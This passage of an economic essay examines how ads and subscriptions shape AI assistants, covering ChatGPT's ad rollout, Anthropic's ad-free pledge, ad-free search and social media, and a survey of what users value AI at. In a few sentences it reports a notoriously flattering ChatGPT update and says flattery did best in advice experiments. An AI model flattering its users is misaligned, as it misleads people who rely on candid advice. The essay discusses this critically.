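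Subscribers can also push back. McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* that OpenAI planned to reduce the limits on its $200-a-month plan, but dropped the idea after complaints and doubled the limits on all its Pro plans. OpenAI evidently decided that keeping those customers was worth the cost of answering more of their requests.

### OpenAI's promises about ads

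Before it showed any ads, OpenAI said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers, advertisers won't see conversations, and users will always have a way to avoid ads. OpenAI also says it doesn't "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer, has said that consumers really want "usefulness" and that the ads should be judged by whether they help people get things done (AdExchanger).

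The way advertisers pay somewhat supports the promise about time. Most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, so an hour's chat about someone's childhood earns OpenAI little. OpenAI also says it keeps ads out of conversations where the user is emotionally vulnerable, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Flattery did best in experiments on personal advice, so the conversations where flattery is most tempting may be among the least valuable to advertisers. But someone who comes to ChatGPT for comfort may return later to plan a holiday, and that conversation can carry ads.

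The separation of ads from answers is partly technical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that writes the reply and another that uses the conversation to find a matching ad. This makes it harder for an advertiser to buy a favourable answer, but managers can still choose a default personality that brings people back more often, even if no advertiser asks them to.

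OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). This is good evidence that people tolerate the ads, but weaker evidence that the answers have stayed impartial, because users would find it hard to notice a small commercial slant.

Several observers expect the promises to loosen. Battelle's *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) called OpenAI's first ads "harmless enough" but compared them to the early ads on Google and Facebook, and noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and objectives. Platform Papers, a newsletter on platform businesses, argues that successful platforms tend to adopt advertising even if they first avoided it, because prominent placement becomes scarce and valuable as they grow.

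OpenAI at first kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was accepting some health and finance advertisers and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. Accepting these advertisers expands the business but doesn't clearly break the original rule, which was about topics and would allow a vitamin ad beside a recipe. The promise about time spent would be harder for outsiders to check, since only OpenAI knows which results it uses to decide whether to keep a change.

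### Giving up messages to avoid ads

Free ChatGPT users can remove ads without paying, but they get fewer messages a day and lose tools such as image generation. TechRadar's *I chose ChatGPT’s ad-free option so you don’t have to* presents this as a choice between an uncluttered conversation and more chances to use the product.

This option could be a useful test of what people want, because choosing it means giving up something they value. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people choose it. Even a good figure would depend heavily on who was choosing, since someone who sends three messages a day gives up almost nothing, while someone who often makes images gives up a lot.

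A few people who think they chat too much might like the lower limit. It resembles a mild commitment device, though they could presumably switch back. Most people who choose it probably just dislike ads, and the assistant they get is no more candid than before.

### Anthropic's promise to stay ad-free

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026. In *Claude is a space to think*, it promised to keep ads out of conversations with Claude and to rely on business contracts and paid subscriptions. Its example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with no advertisers would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one that depends on ads also has to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something.

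Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would encourage a company to increase how long people spend with its assistant and how often they return, when the most useful conversation might be short. The cancellation calculation shows why its own subscriptions don't fully avoid this problem. Business contracts may reduce it, since an employer has less reason to pay for an assistant that keeps its staff chatting, but a supplier that charges by usage still earns more from longer conversations.

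The promise isn't permanent, but Anthropic says it will explain its reasons if it needs to revisit the decision. It also acknowledges that the choice has drawbacks and that other companies could reasonably decide differently. One drawback is that people who can't pay may get less, and OpenAI says it uses ads to support access for them.

Anthropic advertised its decision to keep ads out of Claude around the Super Bowl with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude" (Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*). It is hard to tell whether this won over many consumers. In the March survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a month after the campaign, 18.7% of American AI users reported using Claude, compared with 81.4% for ChatGPT and 55% for Gemini, but these figures don't show how much of Claude's following came from the promise. In April, The Next Web (2026) still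 considered it an open question whether the contrast mattered to the hundreds of millions who use ChatGPT for free.

A jump in Claude's user numbers wouldn't prove that consumers want AI that serves their long-term interests. A Super Bowl campaign brings in users for almost any product by telling millions of people that it exists. Reddit users' opinion of Anthropic's models had also been improving well before the promise to keep Claude ad-free, partly because of the company's coding tool. And people who did switch to escape ads might have had no view on whether Claude was more candid.

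The staggered arrival of ChatGPT's ads offers a better test of whether people moved to Claude because they disliked ads. The ads reached the United States in February; Britain, Brazil and Japan by August; and many other countries only in October. If ads drove people away, they should have moved sooner in the countries that got ads first. Publicity and better models would have affected all these countries at more similar times, although Anthropic's campaign was aimed at Americans.

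### Search and social media without ads

Companies have already tried to sell search engines that work only for their users. Two former Google executives founded Neeva, an ad-free search engine supported by subscriptions, which closed its consumer service in 2023. Its founders wrote that persuading people to pay had been easier than getting them to try a new search engine.

Kagi, another ad-free search engine, has survived. It charges $10 a month for unlimited searches and has tens of thousands of subscribers, compared with Google's billions of users. It also lets people block websites or rank them higher in their results, which brings it closer than most products to serving a user's considered preferences.

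The two cases suggest that a small market exists and that reaching it is expensive. Suppose 50,000 subscribers each leave a company $6 a month after costs. That $3.6 million a year could support a small team but not the training of a leading AI model. A company could sustain a candid assistant at this size by renting a model from a larger company and changing how it behaves. But it would face Neeva's problem, because most people would already have ChatGPT or Gemini on their phones.

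In November 2023, Meta began offering Facebook and Instagram without ads in Europe, at first for €9.99 a month on the web. Very few people have subscribed, which shows that most would rather see ads than pay that price. But the paid version has the same friends, posts and recommendations, so the low uptake doesn't show that people would decline a feed designed to leave them better off.

People seem to mind ads on Facebook fairly little. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a nine-year experiment in which the typical user's annoyance with ads amounted to less than 10% of the benefit they got from the site. People seem to mind ads more on streaming television. Where services sold plans with and without ads, 54% of subscriptions in 2025 were ad-free. Those customers were already paying something, and a break in the middle of a film is harder to ignore than a post they can scroll past. ChatGPT's ads,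 which began as labelled boxes below the answer, are probably more like Facebook's.

### Value that nobody pays for

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to measure what AI is worth to its users. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They used the share who accepted each amount to estimate the full range of valuations.

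In March 2026, the average user would have needed $124.50 to give up AI for a month. Across 115 million American users, that comes to about $172 billion a year. Consumers worldwide paid AI companies an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025, less than a twelfth as much. By this measure, users keep most of the value, and there would seem to be plenty of money available for a better assistant.

The typical user values AI at less than the average, however. Half of users would have given it up for about $11 or less, which is below the $20 in the earlier calculation. People who value AI far more, including the 12% who turned down $500, raise the average. A company may find it easier to make a few dollars by selling the typical user's attention to advertisers than to persuade that user to subscribe.

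The offers were also hypothetical, and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. More importantly, the question was about losing every AI tool at once. If someone values ChatGPT at $100 a month and would get $95 of value from a free rival, they would pay at most $5 for ChatGPT, however much they would miss AI as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, or between people who used one product and those who used several. This suggests that many see the products as close substitutes.

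By the same arithmetic, a candid assistant could still charge that person $9.50 a month if it made AI 10% more valuable to them than the free rival did. But they would have to recognise the improvement, and people often can't do that when the improvement is more truthful advice.

Regular users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users, while having a paid subscription added only about $3 once the researchers accounted for use and other characteristics. A company can't conclude from this that more use means more benefit, because people who benefit more may use AI more, or heavy users may have grown attached to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures leave out possible harms such as digital addiction and loss of expertise, so a high valuation isn't proof that an assistant serves someone's long-term interests.

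### Paying for candour or for fewer ads

ChatGPT Plus subscribers get stronger models and higher limits as well as no ads, and they could be paying their $20 for any of these. People were buying Plus long before ChatGPT had ads, so much of the demand must be for the other features.

An assistant without ads can still flatter its users. OpenAI released its most notoriously flattering update when ChatGPT carried no advertising. It later brought GPT-4o back only for paying customers, which made the more flattering assistant a benefit of subscribing. An assistant with ads could also be candid. For example, it could tell a user that their business plan is weak and show a labelled ad for accounting software below the answer.

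To separate the two kinds of demand, a company could offer randomly chosen users one of four versions of the same assistant, with the same model and limits, and take real bids for a month of each. The average bids might look like this:

| | Ordinary assistant | Candid assistant |
|---|---|---|
| With ads | $6 | $7 |
| Without ads | $10 | $11 |

If, hypothetically, people would pay $4 to avoid ads but only $1 for candour, a company that compared its ordinary assistant with ads to a candid one without them would find that people would pay $5 more for the second. It could easily attribute the whole $5 to candour.

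The bids would still reflect what people expect from the assistant, not what it does for them. The company could collect bids again after three months of use and measure whether people who had the candid version had made better decisions or learned more. If candour helped but the bids for it stayed at $1, the problem would be that people didn't notice the benefit or didn't care about it, and switching from ads to subscriptions wouldn't solve that.
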